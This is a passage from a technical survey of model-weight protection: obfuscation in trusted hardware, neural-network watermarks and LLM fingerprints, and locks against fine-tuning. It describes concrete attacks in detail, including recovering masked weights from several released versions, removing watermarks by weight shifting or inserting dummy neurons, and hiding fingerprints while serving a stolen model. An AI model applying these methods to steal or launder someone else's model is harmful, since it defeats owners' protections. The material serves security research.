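For example, suppose the owner of a model obfuscated with *NNSplitter* released a new file every week, using a sparse mask to alter different weights each time. A weight that is 0.7 in the first file and 0.1 in the second must be altered in at least one of them, and a value of 0.1 in a third file would show that the first was altered. With three files, an attacker could find nearly every altered weight and its original value without any public model.

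If the owner refreshes all four blocks at once, the thief has to align the columns before comparing entries. The paper outlines a way to do this by repeating the rank test on small random selections of rows. A selection without altered entries gives the expected rank, and a selection that includes one usually gives a higher rank. After many repetitions, the altered positions are those that keep appearing in high-rank selections. The paper gives no measurements for this variant.

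Even a dense random mask would slowly leak the weights under this schedule. If the random numbers are ten times as large as the weights, averaging 10,000 versions reduces the noise to a tenth of the weights' size.

Refreshing also weakens the masks with many directions that Liu and colleagues tried as a fix for ArrowCloak. Those masks hide some private values from a thief who has only one version, but other versions would reveal them. The equations in Collapse need six times as many independent directions as the mask has, so in a layer with 768 directions they could still work against a 128-direction mask. The alignment test would work poorly against a mask that large, but ArrowRevelio's matching did not.

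Keeping the secrets fixed doesn't solve the problem either. ArrowRevelio needs only one version, and *NNSplitter*, TransLinkGuard and TSQP all failed with fixed secrets. Saini and colleagues showed that reusing the random noise that hides a layer's inputs exposes the secrets. Zhou, Li and colleagues didn't compare accuracy at different refresh rates, so the evidence that frequent changes are dangerous is the algebra and the near-perfect mask removal from four versions.

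### The extended scheme

Collapse depends on each released column coming from a single original. To prevent this, Zhou, Li and colleagues add a mixing matrix M that blends columns in pairs. For each pair, the owner picks two secret numbers α and β and multiplies the two columns by

B = [1, α; β, 1 + αβ], with inverse B⁻¹ = [1 + αβ, −α; −β, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. With α = 2 and β = 3, the small layer's rows become (−2.5, −6) and (12, 28). For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 7 and 16. The TEE recovers 7 × 7 − 16 × 3 = 1 and −7 × 2 + 16 × 1 = 2. Because each column mixes with only one other, the work grows in proportion to the number of columns.

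The full version also mixes the rows. The TEE multiplies the input by a second mixing matrix M₁ before sending it out, and the owner builds the inverse of M₁ into the weights:

X′ = XM₁ and W′ = M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂

The GPU's product is then X(W + S + L)M₂. The TEE undoes M₂ and subtracts the masks' contributions.

Against this scheme, copies made with Collapse averaged 62.23%, or 1.00 times the black-box baseline, compared with 89.67% for the best earlier scheme in each test. The average covers nine settings, without BERT-base on QNLI, and hides a wide spread:

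| Model | Task | Black-box baseline | Copy under the extended scheme | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 53.40% | 0.78 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 45.80% | 35.86% | 0.78 |
| BERT-base | SST-2 | 58.20% | 59.97% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MNLI | 66.41% | 66.99% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | QNLI | 62.11% | 70.75% | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 51.17% | 66.94% | 1.31 |
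| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MNLI | 72.36% | 74.74% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | QNLI | 67.58% | 67.48% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SST-2 | 69.53% | 63.96% | 0.92 |

The low multiples don't offset the high ones, because a thief whose copy scored 35.86% would train the public model instead and get 45.80%. Using the better of the two in each test, the thief would average about 65.6%, compared with 62.4% for the black-box baseline alone. Part of this small advantage comes from picking the higher of two noisy numbers. The 1.31 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2 may also be due more to the weak baseline there than to the leaked weights.

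A larger uncertainty is that Zhou, Li and colleagues used Collapse with the same settings as before, even though Collapse assumes unmixed columns. They leave attacks on M₁ and M₂ to future work and claim no general security. ArrowCloak also looked secure until someone designed an attack for it. If only the columns were mixed, each released column would blend two originals. A 768-column layer has 294,528 possible pairs, so an adapted attack could check them all against the public model. Mixing the rows as well makes that search harder, but how much harder is unknown.

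The extra mixing added little time. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the extended scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's own computation took about 5 milliseconds of that, and almost all the rest was spent on the TEE's work and on moving data between the TEE and the GPU. The comparison doesn't include running the whole block inside the TEE, so it doesn't show whether the prototype saves time.

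### Other schemes from 2026

Zheng and colleagues released *MirageNet* in January, eight months before Collapse. It protects convolutional networks with a scheme called ConvShatter, in which the owner subtracts a weighted sum of random filters from every real filter. The GPU receives the resulting filters, the random filters and some decoys in shuffled order, and the TEE adds the missing sum back to each output.

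Zheng and colleagues tested it on four image networks against query-based copying, cosine matching, statistical searches for decoys, and fine-tuning on 1% to 10% of the training data. Copies were 0.56 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.14 times for GroupCover. As with the extended scheme, a figure so far below 1 shows only that the thief would have made a more accurate copy by starting from the public model.

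Zheng and colleagues did not test an attack that looks for structure shared by all the filters, though ConvShatter has plenty of it. In the published algorithm, the owner subtracts the same sum from every filter in a layer, which leaves the differences between filters unchanged. If two filters are (3, 4) and (1, −4) and the sum is (10, 20), the released versions are (−7, −16) and (−9, −24), and their difference is still (2, 8). A thief could therefore compare these differences with those in the public model, though the decoys and the shuffled input channels would complicate the search. As extra protection, they recommend new permutations for each session. If the owner also changes the random filters each time, that would supply the several versions that Collapse relies on.

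*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also blends columns, using small blocks of Householder matrices (reflections) between random permutations. The disguised values pass through several layers on the GPU before returning to the TEE, which makes the scheme up to 13.8 times faster than earlier ones. The paper reports strong security, but it appeared before Collapse. Reflections and permutations leave a matrix's singular values (the strengths of its main directions) unchanged. These don't reveal the weights by themselves, but a thief could compare them with the public model's.

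*MOSAIC*, by Chiang and colleagues, bases its security on the difficulty of Learning with Errors and a related problem rather than on a list of failed attacks, according to a summary by the security firm zkSecurity. The firm also says that *MOSAIC* runs models with around 70 billion weights. Unlike the exact schemes above, *MOSAIC* leaves some noise in its outputs.

*MOSAIC* needs too much memory and computation to run on phones. In a September 2026 benchmark, *Maverick* (2026), a competing system, ran *MOSAIC* on one trusted and three untrusted data-centre GPUs because the masked weights took up about 290 GB. The untrusted GPUs needed 479 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 22 for *Maverick*. However, *Maverick* uses one untrusted GPU, prepares its masks in advance and offers different guarantees.

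## Watermarks and fingerprints that must outlast fine-tuning

A stolen watermarked model already works, so the thief only has to remove the watermark while keeping the model accurate, which has proved easier than repairing a damaged model. In *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) removed all eleven watermarks they tested, lowering accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Fingerprints in language models survive some fine-tuning tests and fail others, and anyone who serves a stolen model to the public can often hide the fingerprint without removing it.

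### Keeping accuracy instead of gaining it

An obfuscated image classifier is only about 10% accurate when stolen, so the thief has to recover the rest of its accuracy by fine-tuning. A watermarked classifier is already about 93% accurate, and almost any change to its weights helps the thief if it disturbs the watermark more than it disturbs the model's ordinary answers.

An obfuscated model must stay useless after fine-tuning, but a watermark only has to last as long as the model is worth stealing. Setting every weight to zero erases any mark, but owners needn't worry about this because it also destroys the model. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) builds this into its definition of a hard-to-remove mark, which requires that the stolen weights save the attacker no time. If an attacker can erase the mark and keep the accuracy in a given time, the same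 method must also produce an equally accurate model in that time from any other starting weights.

Lukas and colleagues use a more practical test, counting an attack as successful if the mark falls below the owner's detection threshold and the model loses no more than five points of accuracy.

### A bit string read from the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the first watermark for neural networks. The owner picks one layer, averages its filters and writes the result as a list of numbers *w*. A secret matrix X then turns this list into bits:

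bit *j* = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose *w* is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and the rows of X are (1, −2, 1) and (1, 2, −1). The sums are 0.7 and −0.3, so the bits are 1 and 0, but the weights look ordinary to someone without X.

To make the bits match a chosen message *b*, the owner adds a penalty to the loss during training:

total loss = task loss − λ Σⱼ [*b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ)], where *y*ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ)

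The function σ maps each sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the penalty shrinks as each *y*ⱼ approaches the bit it should represent. Networks have many more weights than they need, so training can usually satisfy the penalty without reducing accuracy on the task. With a 256-bit message, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network. Editing a finished network's weights to fit the message instead raised the error to 10.57% by the time every bit was correct.

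Uchida and colleagues then trained the marked network again on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, and all 256 bits survived. The bits also survived when the researchers marked a network trained on a different set of pictures, Caltech-101, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. But writing a second 256-bit watermark into the same layer corrupted 30.9% of the original bits when that layer was an early one with 576 averaged weights, and only 0.4% when it was a later one with 2,304.

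### Secret inputs with planted answers

An owner can read Uchida and colleagues' mark only with access to the suspect model's weights. Adi and colleagues wanted a mark that an owner could check by asking questions. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and trained the network on them along with its normal data. The secret key is the list of images *t*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, and the owner claims the model if

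(number of images for which model(*t*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / 100 ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small allowance for mistakes. The marked CIFAR-10 network gave all 100 planted answers, while an unmarked one matched 7. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed. To stop anyone from inventing a key after seeing a model, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to it in advance, which fixes the list without revealing it.

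Adi and colleagues gave their attacker as much data and as many epochs as the owner had used. The attacker trained either the last layer or all the layers, starting with the last layer's weights either unchanged or reset to random values. Networks watermarked from the start of training kept roughly the same accuracy on the secret images under all four attacks. Watermarks added to an already trained network were weaker, and resetting the last layer before training all the layers removed much of the watermark on CIFAR-100.

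Fine-tuning on a new task weakened the mark further. The CIFAR-10 network still gave 72% of the planted answers after fine-tuning on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs. A network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gave 24% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Even 24% would still be strong evidence of theft, because an unmarked network gave none of the planted answers. The researchers had to restore the original output layer for these checks, so the owner would again need access to the weights.

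### Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate

The attacker in these tests had plenty of data but used a very small learning rate. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.001, the last rate they had used in training and a hundredth of the starting rate. *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with a rate that began at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 epochs. The network barely changed at around 0.001, changed noticeably at about 0.005, and lost the planted answers only at higher rates.

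Normal accuracy also fell each time the learning rate doubled, but recovered over the next 20 epochs. The model kept giving the planted answers less and less often because the attacker's data contained no examples of them. REFIT therefore starts at a high learning rate, such as 0.05, and lowers it gradually.

With little data, a high rate also makes the network forget part of its real task. REFIT has two remedies. One penalises changes to weights that matter for normal images:

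total loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the stolen value of weight *i*, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the model's answers depend on that weight. The thief estimates Fᵢ from clean images, so a weight that matters only for the secret images has a low Fᵢ and can change freely. The other remedy is to download unlabelled pictures and label them with the stolen model.

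The table shows results for Adi and colleagues' type of watermark when the thief had 20% of the labelled training data. In every case, the rate of planted answers fell below the detection threshold, which was 20% for CIFAR-10, 10% for CIFAR-100 and 3% for ImageNet32. ImageNet32 is a version of ImageNet with very small pictures, and the test used 500 of its classes.

| Dataset | Watermarked model | Trained from random weights | Fine-tuned at a high rate | Best version of REFIT |
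|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.63% | 87.40% | 91.19% | 92.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.37% | 56.72% | 68.55% | 71.02% |
| ImageNet32 | 60.04% | 42.53% | 53.05% | 57.04% |

The thief loses one to three points of accuracy but still ends up 5 to 15 points ahead of someone who trained on the same labelled images without the stolen weights. With 80% of the CIFAR data, fine-tuning at a high learning rate removed the marks and raised accuracy slightly above the stolen model's. When the thief had only unlabelled images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.48% for this type of mark and 92.53% for one that overlays the same text on every secret image.

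The column for random weights provides a comparison that the fine-tuning tests on obfuscated models lack. *NNSplitter*'s damaged VGG-11 reached 48.75% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on 5,000 images. In this column, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached 87.40% with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 66.15% with the 5,000 labelled images of STL-10, which also has ten classes. The networks and data differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that *NNSplitter*'s attacker would have done better starting from random weights than from the stolen ones.

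Removing some watermarks lowers a stolen model's accuracy more than removing others. When Chen and colleagues removed the text-overlay mark using 20% of the labelled data on ImageNet32, accuracy fell by 1.5 points (from 60.26% to 58.75%), half as much as when they removed Adi and colleagues' type.

### Eleven schemes against one set of attacks

Watermark designers usually choose which attacks to test their own schemes against. Lukas and colleagues instead tested eleven schemes against the same large collection of attacks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and let both the owner and the attacker pick their best settings.

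They also had to define a surviving mark, because most of the original papers gave no threshold. They generated 100 random keys for each scheme and checked them against 20 or 30 unmarked models. A mark counts as surviving if it matches its key better than about 95% of these accidental matches. The threshold is about 58% of the bits for Uchida and colleagues' scheme and about 15% of the planted answers for Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10.

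No scheme withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, the loss was three points for one scheme and at most two for the others.

Only one of the attacks that modify the stolen weights worked against Uchida and colleagues' mark. Weight shifting subtracts a multiple of the average filter from every filter in the layer, adds a little noise and then fine-tunes:

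W′ᵢ = W*ᵢ* − λ₁W̄ − λ₂A

W̄ is the average filter and A is random noise. Without the noise, the new average is (1 − λ₁)W̄. With λ₁ = 1.5, the earlier list (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) becomes (−0.1, 0.05, −0.15) and the sums become −0.35 and 0.15, so both bits flip. The thief needs to know how the scheme works but doesn't need the secret matrix, because flipping the sign of the average flips the sign of every possible sum.

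Transfer learning was the most effective attack overall. The thief takes a public model trained on other pictures and trains it further on the stolen model's answers. This removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10, and combined with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less confident, it also removed all eleven on ImageNet. Because the thief copies no weights, a bit string stored in them is lost, and planted answers can survive only if the new model happens to learn them from the stolen model's behaviour.

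This thief does what the black-box attacker does to an obfuscated model, but with unlimited free queries. Computing power is no obstacle, since Lukas and colleagues put the cost of transfer learning on ImageNet at about $10, compared with $43 for training from scratch. Data is a bigger obstacle, because a successful attack needed about 5,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet. The attacks that modified the weights also assumed access to up to a third of the training set.

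Papers on newer designs report better results. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes a watermark that still let the owner confirm theft after fine-tuning, pruning and reduced numerical precision, as long as the model remained usable. The paper also tests the watermark on copies trained on the model's answers. These are standard attacks, though, and weight shifting shows how much more an attacker who knows the scheme can do.

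### Changing the structure but not the answers

A thief can also scramble a watermark in the weights without data, training or any loss of accuracy. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding dummy neurons, which leave every output of the network unchanged.

Suppose a unit's output is 4 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.6, so it contributes 2.4. The thief replaces the unit with two copies and gives them outgoing weights of 0.9 and −0.3. The copies contribute 3.6 and −1.2, which add up to 2.4. Another method adds a group of identical new units whose outgoing weights sum to zero.

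Identical units would be easy to spot, so the thief disguises them. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change a ReLU network's output, and neither does shuffling the units if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The thief hides the model from its owner with the same transformations that TransLinkGuard and ShadowNet use to protect models from theft.

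Shuffling alone can destroy Uchida and colleagues' watermark. If the thief reorders the previous layer so that the list (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.2, −0.1), the two sums become −0.2 and 0.8, which flips both bits.

Yan and colleagues attacked nine schemes that store marks in weights or internal values, including the passports of Fan and colleagues. The attack adds extra units to the network, and eight of the nine verification programs could not run because the layers no longer had the expected size. The researchers then added a step that deletes the least important units until the size fits. Most marks were still unreadable, usually with fewer than 5% extra units. One scheme, which hides a QR code in the pattern of deleted weights, held up once its program could handle the extra units.

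An owner who knows the attack can find units with proportional incoming weights and merge them again. Merging removed all the dummy units but did not restore the original scales, and all nine watermarks still had error rates high enough to count as removed. The owner can also compare the suspect copy with the original model to work out the order and scale of the units, and then read the watermark. ArrowMatch uses a similar comparison with a public ancestor to recover a disguised model, so the method that defeats many obfuscation schemes could also help recover a watermark.

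The same attack affects some fingerprints that need no inserted mark. DeepJudge, a tool that compares a suspect model's behaviour and internal values with the original's, could not compare layers of different sizes. After the size-fixing step, it identified copies with split units, but not copies with added groups of units that cancel out.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling

Planted answers are immune to dummy neurons because the model's answers don't change. The two types of mark therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses:

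| Change to the stolen model | Bit string in the weights | Planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the largest weights | Not tested, probably little effect | Not tested |
| Pruning the smallest weights | No wrong bits with 65% of the layer removed, 2 of 256 with 80% removed | Fade roughly in step with normal accuracy |
| Multiplying a whole layer by one positive number | No effect, because the sums keep their signs | No effect if the next layer compensates |
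| Rescaling or reordering single units, with compensation | Can scramble the bits | No effect |

Neither Uchida et al. nor Adi et al. tested clipping, and Lukas et al. did not include it among their attacks. It would probably work badly. Clipping helps against *NNSplitter* because a few large errors cause most of the damage, but a random secret matrix spreads the watermark over all the weights. Uchida et al. found that the distribution of weights looked the same with and without the watermark. If clipping reduced the third number in (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) to 0.2, the sums would be 0.6 and −0.2, and both bits would survive.

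They also tried a version that stores each bit in a single averaged weight. This pushed many of the layer's weights up to about 2, where a thief could easily notice them. If the thief then clipped these weights, they would shrink but keep their signs, so the bits would probably remain.

Chen and colleagues found no pruning rate that removed watermarks based on planted answers without damaging the model. Pruning and then fine-tuning did remove watermarks, but left the model less accurate than REFIT did.

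### Certified watermarks

Later attacks tend to defeat each new watermark, so Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) designed one with a mathematical guarantee in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*. No attack can remove it without changing the weights by more than a certain distance, measured as the norm of the list of changes.

The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which judges the mark by its average over many copies of the model with random noise in their weights. A small shift in the weights produces a nearly identical collection of noisy copies, so the average can't change much. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of the noisy copies carry the mark, then after a change of distance *d* the share is at least

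Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If 99% of the noisy copies carry the mark, at least 91% still do after a change of σ, and at least 63% after a change of 2σ.

A distance of 2σ is short in a large network. Spread evenly over the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, it moves each weight by only about 0.0006σ, roughly 1/1,700 of the noise that the model already has to tolerate. Ordinary fine-tuning can go much further. In the language models discussed earlier, it moved each weight by about 3.5% of a typical weight's size, which adds up to a distance of about 27 typical weights over one 768 × 768 layer. If σ were a tenth of a typical weight, 2σ would be only 0.2 typical weights.

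Shuffling a layer's units also moves the weights a long way without reducing accuracy. The guarantee no longer applies after such changes. The mark may well survive them, and Bansal and colleagues report that theirs was harder to remove in practice than earlier ones, but the evidence for this is again a set of failed attacks.

### Fingerprints in language models

Most fingerprints for language models use secret questions. Some designers, including Adi and colleagues, train the model to give planted answers. Others leave the weights alone and search for odd strings of text that draw a particular answer only from this model. Fingerprinting has helped in at least one real dispute. In 2024, public scrutiny of this kind led to the withdrawal of Llama3-V, which was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit.

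Tests of whether inserted fingerprints survive fine-tuning give conflicting results, even for the same scheme. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to give a fixed answer to strings of rare tokens. In *DNF* (2026), the fingerprint still worked every time after two rounds of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each. *KinGuard* (2026) describes a version of the scheme as unreliable after two epochs on datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), fine-tuning on another dataset reduced the fingerprint's success rate to 0% on two small models and 40% on Llama-3.1-8B.

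The amount and type of training data probably explain much of this, so "survives fine-tuning" is hard to interpret without them. Each paper also compares Instructional Fingerprinting with its own method and reports that its own method does well. The results are more consistent for Chain&Hash, which uses natural-sounding questions. *KinGuard* reports that fine-tuning completely erased the Chain&Hash fingerprint, and *DNF* reports the same for what appears to be the same scheme.

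Some newer fingerprints survive fine-tuning better. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a fingerprint by training the model to forget particular facts, but further fine-tuning gradually brings those facts back.

A thief can also merge models, which takes no training. Merging averages the weights of the stolen model with those of another model of the same design:

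θ(merged) = αθ(stolen) + (1 − α)θ(other)

*DNF* found that the natural-question fingerprint had largely vanished after merging once the stolen model's share α fell to 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the merging method. Instructional Fingerprinting held up well in *DNF*'s tests but disappeared quickly in *KinGuard*'s. *KinGuard*'s own fingerprint stayed near 100% at every ratio when a LLaMA2-7B model was merged with one trained for mathematics.

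*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect separation of stolen and unrelated models at every merge ratio, while an older method, TRAP, fell to chance. The test merged Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B, the chat model built from it. Even a merge that consists mostly of the chat model is closely related to the stolen model, so the fingerprint may have been easier to detect than it would be after a merge with an unrelated model.

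By late 2026, researchers were running a wider range of tests. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) merges fingerprinted models with other fine-tuned models at nine ratios and also tests the fingerprints against pruning, changed instructions and paraphrased questions. *AttnDiff* (2026), which looks for identifying patterns in a model's attention, includes an attacker who tries to suppress them.

### Hiding a fingerprint without erasing it

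A thief who offers the stolen model as an online service doesn't have to remove the fingerprint, because the owner sees only the model's answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes against such a thief, who knows how each scheme works and controls the weights but doesn't know the owner's secret questions.

Their simplest attack blocks the model's most likely words at the start of each answer. Suppose the secret question is "What is the capital of France?" and the planted answer is "Paris". The model's three most likely first words might be "Paris", "paris" and "The". If the host blocks the first two, the answer begins with "The", and an owner who checks whether it starts with exactly "Paris" finds no match.

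An owner can search the whole answer for the keyword instead, which forces the host to interfere more and makes ordinary answers worse. The host can limit this harm by interfering only where the model assigns unusually high probability to its output, since models tend to assign much higher probability to memorised answers than to normal ones. Fingerprints that use odd strings of text are even easier to avoid, because the host can refuse questions that look like gibberish.

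Nasery and colleagues measured the share of secret questions that failed to identify the model. It was 100% for eight of the ten schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain&Hash, 94% for the ninth, and 65% for the tenth. The tenth scheme puts a faint statistical pattern into all the model's answers on certain subjects. The host can learn parts of that pattern from ordinary answers and suppress them, but has no single planted answer to block. The paper's abstract says all ten schemes were completely bypassed, which overstates the result for the tenth.

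The attacks reduce accuracy only slightly on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They also leave the fingerprint in the weights, so an owner who obtains the file, perhaps through a court, could still run the check.

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another attack, available to a host that has other models. It compares the likely next words from several models and keeps only those they share. A planted answer is likely in only one of them, so it is discarded, and the paper reports that the secret questions stopped working completely. The paper compares this attack with MEraser, which fine-tunes the model first on mismatched questions and answers to break the planted link, then on clean data to repair the rest of the model.

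A fingerprint therefore has to do more than survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated data tests whether a mark fades by accident, but a host who wants to avoid detection doesn't have to change the weights.

### Combining a watermark with access control

An owner can use a watermark to back up active protection. ActiveGuard, a 2021 scheme for image classifiers, gives each authorised user an altered image as a personal key. Its designers call these images fingerprints, though they identify the user rather than the model. An added control layer spoils the model's answers for anyone who doesn't present a valid key. The weights also carry a watermark, so the owner can still try to prove ownership if someone gets past the control layer.

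The control layer is probably the weaker part against a thief who has the file. If the layer is separate from the trained weights, the thief can delete it and keep a working model without any fine-tuning. *NNSplitter* and the schemes that disguise every weight don't have this problem, because the damage is in the weights. The thief would still have to deal with the watermark, but a mark in the weights may be vulnerable to weight shifting and dummy neurons. Neither Lukas and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested ActiveGuard.

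Combining a watermark with obfuscated weights might protect the owner better, but the two could also interfere with each other. A thief who fine-tunes a badly damaged model must change the weights a lot, and REFIT shows that large changes can erase planted answers even when nobody is trying to preserve or remove them. Researchers testing the combination would have to restore the model's accuracy before checking whether the watermark is still there.

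## Making weights hard to fine-tune without a secret key

An owner can publish a working model and try to make it hard to retrain for other purposes. This needs no secret key or TEE. The published methods slow retraining, sometimes a great deal, but in tests attackers overcame most of them by training for longer, changing the training settings or rewriting the weights in an equivalent form.

### The aim

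These methods are meant to stop people from adapting a released model, for example by training a general image classifier to guess ethnicity from faces. Unlike obfuscation, they leave the model working for everyone, so they don't protect against copying.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define success as a ratio of costs:

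cost(locked model → *p*) ≥ κ × cost(original model → *p*)

Here *p* is the performance the attacker wants on the new task, and κ, the locking factor, is greater than 1. If adapting the original model costs $100 and κ is 10, the attacker must pay at least $1,000 whatever method they use, even if they know exactly how the lock works. No lock can raise the cost without limit, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch or on the locked model's answers.

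### Training against a simulated attacker

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, introduced non-fine-tunable learning, which blocks chosen tasks and leaves others alone. The owner looks for weights θ that

minimise μ × L(original task, θ) − L(restricted task, φ(θ))

L is the loss, φ(θ) is the model after an attacker has fine-tuned it, and μ sets the balance between the two aims. No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so the owner simulates it:

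1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on the restricted task for 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.
2. Measure the copy's error after each step and add up the errors.
3. Change the original model's weights in the direction that increases this total.
4. Train the original model on its permitted task to repair any harm, then repeat.

Step 3 needs a different loss from the usual one, whose gradient grows as the model gets worse, so training never converges. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that class's score is 0.99. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − *y*), where *y* is the probability of the right class. The gradient in the same case is only 0.01, so training slows down as *y* approaches zero.

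They trained an image classifier on ImageNette, a set of ten easy classes, and restricted it from learning CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning with four optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes):

| Optimiser | Random weights, 20 epochs | Unprotected model, 20 epochs | *SOPHON*, 20 epochs | *SOPHON*, 50 epochs |
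|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | Not reported |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

After 20 epochs, the protected weights were a worse starting point than random ones with every optimiser, which is what the owner wants. After 50 epochs with Adadelta or Adam, the protected model scored 12 to 14 points higher than the randomly initialised network had after 20. Adagrad's results had a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs recovered and others barely improved.

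The length of training probably explains Adam's success. Unfamiliarity can't, because Deng and colleagues used Adam in their own simulations. Each simulated attack lasted 50 steps, while 50 epochs is about 12,500 steps. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a persistent attacker eventually gets better results than training from scratch would give, but point out that this takes about ten times as many epochs. The conference reviewers counted any such gain as a partial success for the attacker, and doubted whether the results would carry over to training methods that the paper had not tested.

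The protected model may also have kept much of the ability it seemed to have lost. At very low learning rates, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. To score that far below chance, a network must still distinguish the classes well enough to avoid the right one.

### Curvature and the learning rate

Spectral deformation blocks training on every task, harmless ones included. It exploits a limit on the learning rate. The gradient changes as a weight moves, and curvature measures how fast. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots the low point and ends up worse than it started. For a bowl-shaped loss, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, give the range of learning rates η at which each step reduces the loss:

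0 < η < 2 / σmax

σmax is the largest curvature in any direction. It is the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

Suppose a network has two weights in a row, so its output is *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*. If both weights and the input are 1, the output is 1. An attacker wants to raise it to 1.2 and uses half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for *w*₁ is the error, −0.2, times *w*₂, and the gradient for *w*₂ has the same value. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises both weights to 1.02 and the output to about 1.04.

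Suppose the owner had multiplied *w*₂ by 100 and divided *w*₁ by 100. The output is still 1, but the gradient for *w*₁ is 100 times larger. A step at the same learning rate moves *w*₁ from 0.01 to 2.01 and the output from 1 to 201. Curvature rises from about 2 to 10,000, so the limit on the learning rate falls from about 1 to 0.0002.

The attacker can use a learning rate of 0.0001, but the rest of the network then trains slowly. At that rate, a weight there with a curvature of 1 needs about 6,900 steps to halve its error, compared with one step at a rate of 0.5. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number, and a high one tends to make training slow.

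In a full network, a weight matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, proved that it sets a floor under the curvature:

σmax ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of one weight matrix. A and C stand for the parts of the network on either side of it, and the cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up with those parts. If they line up badly, the floor is low, so the method raises several singular values in several layers.

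### Spectral deformation

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues (2025), in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presented the idea as a lock on all further training and compared it with digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music. The 2026 version, SpecDef, takes a finished model and needs no training:

1. Pick a few layers and calculate the singular values and directions of each weight matrix.
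2. Multiply the largest singular values by a number α.
3. Insert an extra layer that divides the same directions by α, so the model's answers stay the same.

For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Multiplying the larger one by α = 1,000 changes the rows to (3,000, 0) and (0, 1), and the extra layer has rows (0.001, 0) and (0, 1).

The owner makes α so large that any stable learning rate is too small to be useful, while higher rates wreck the model. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about one in a million, because the weight changes are too small to have any effect.

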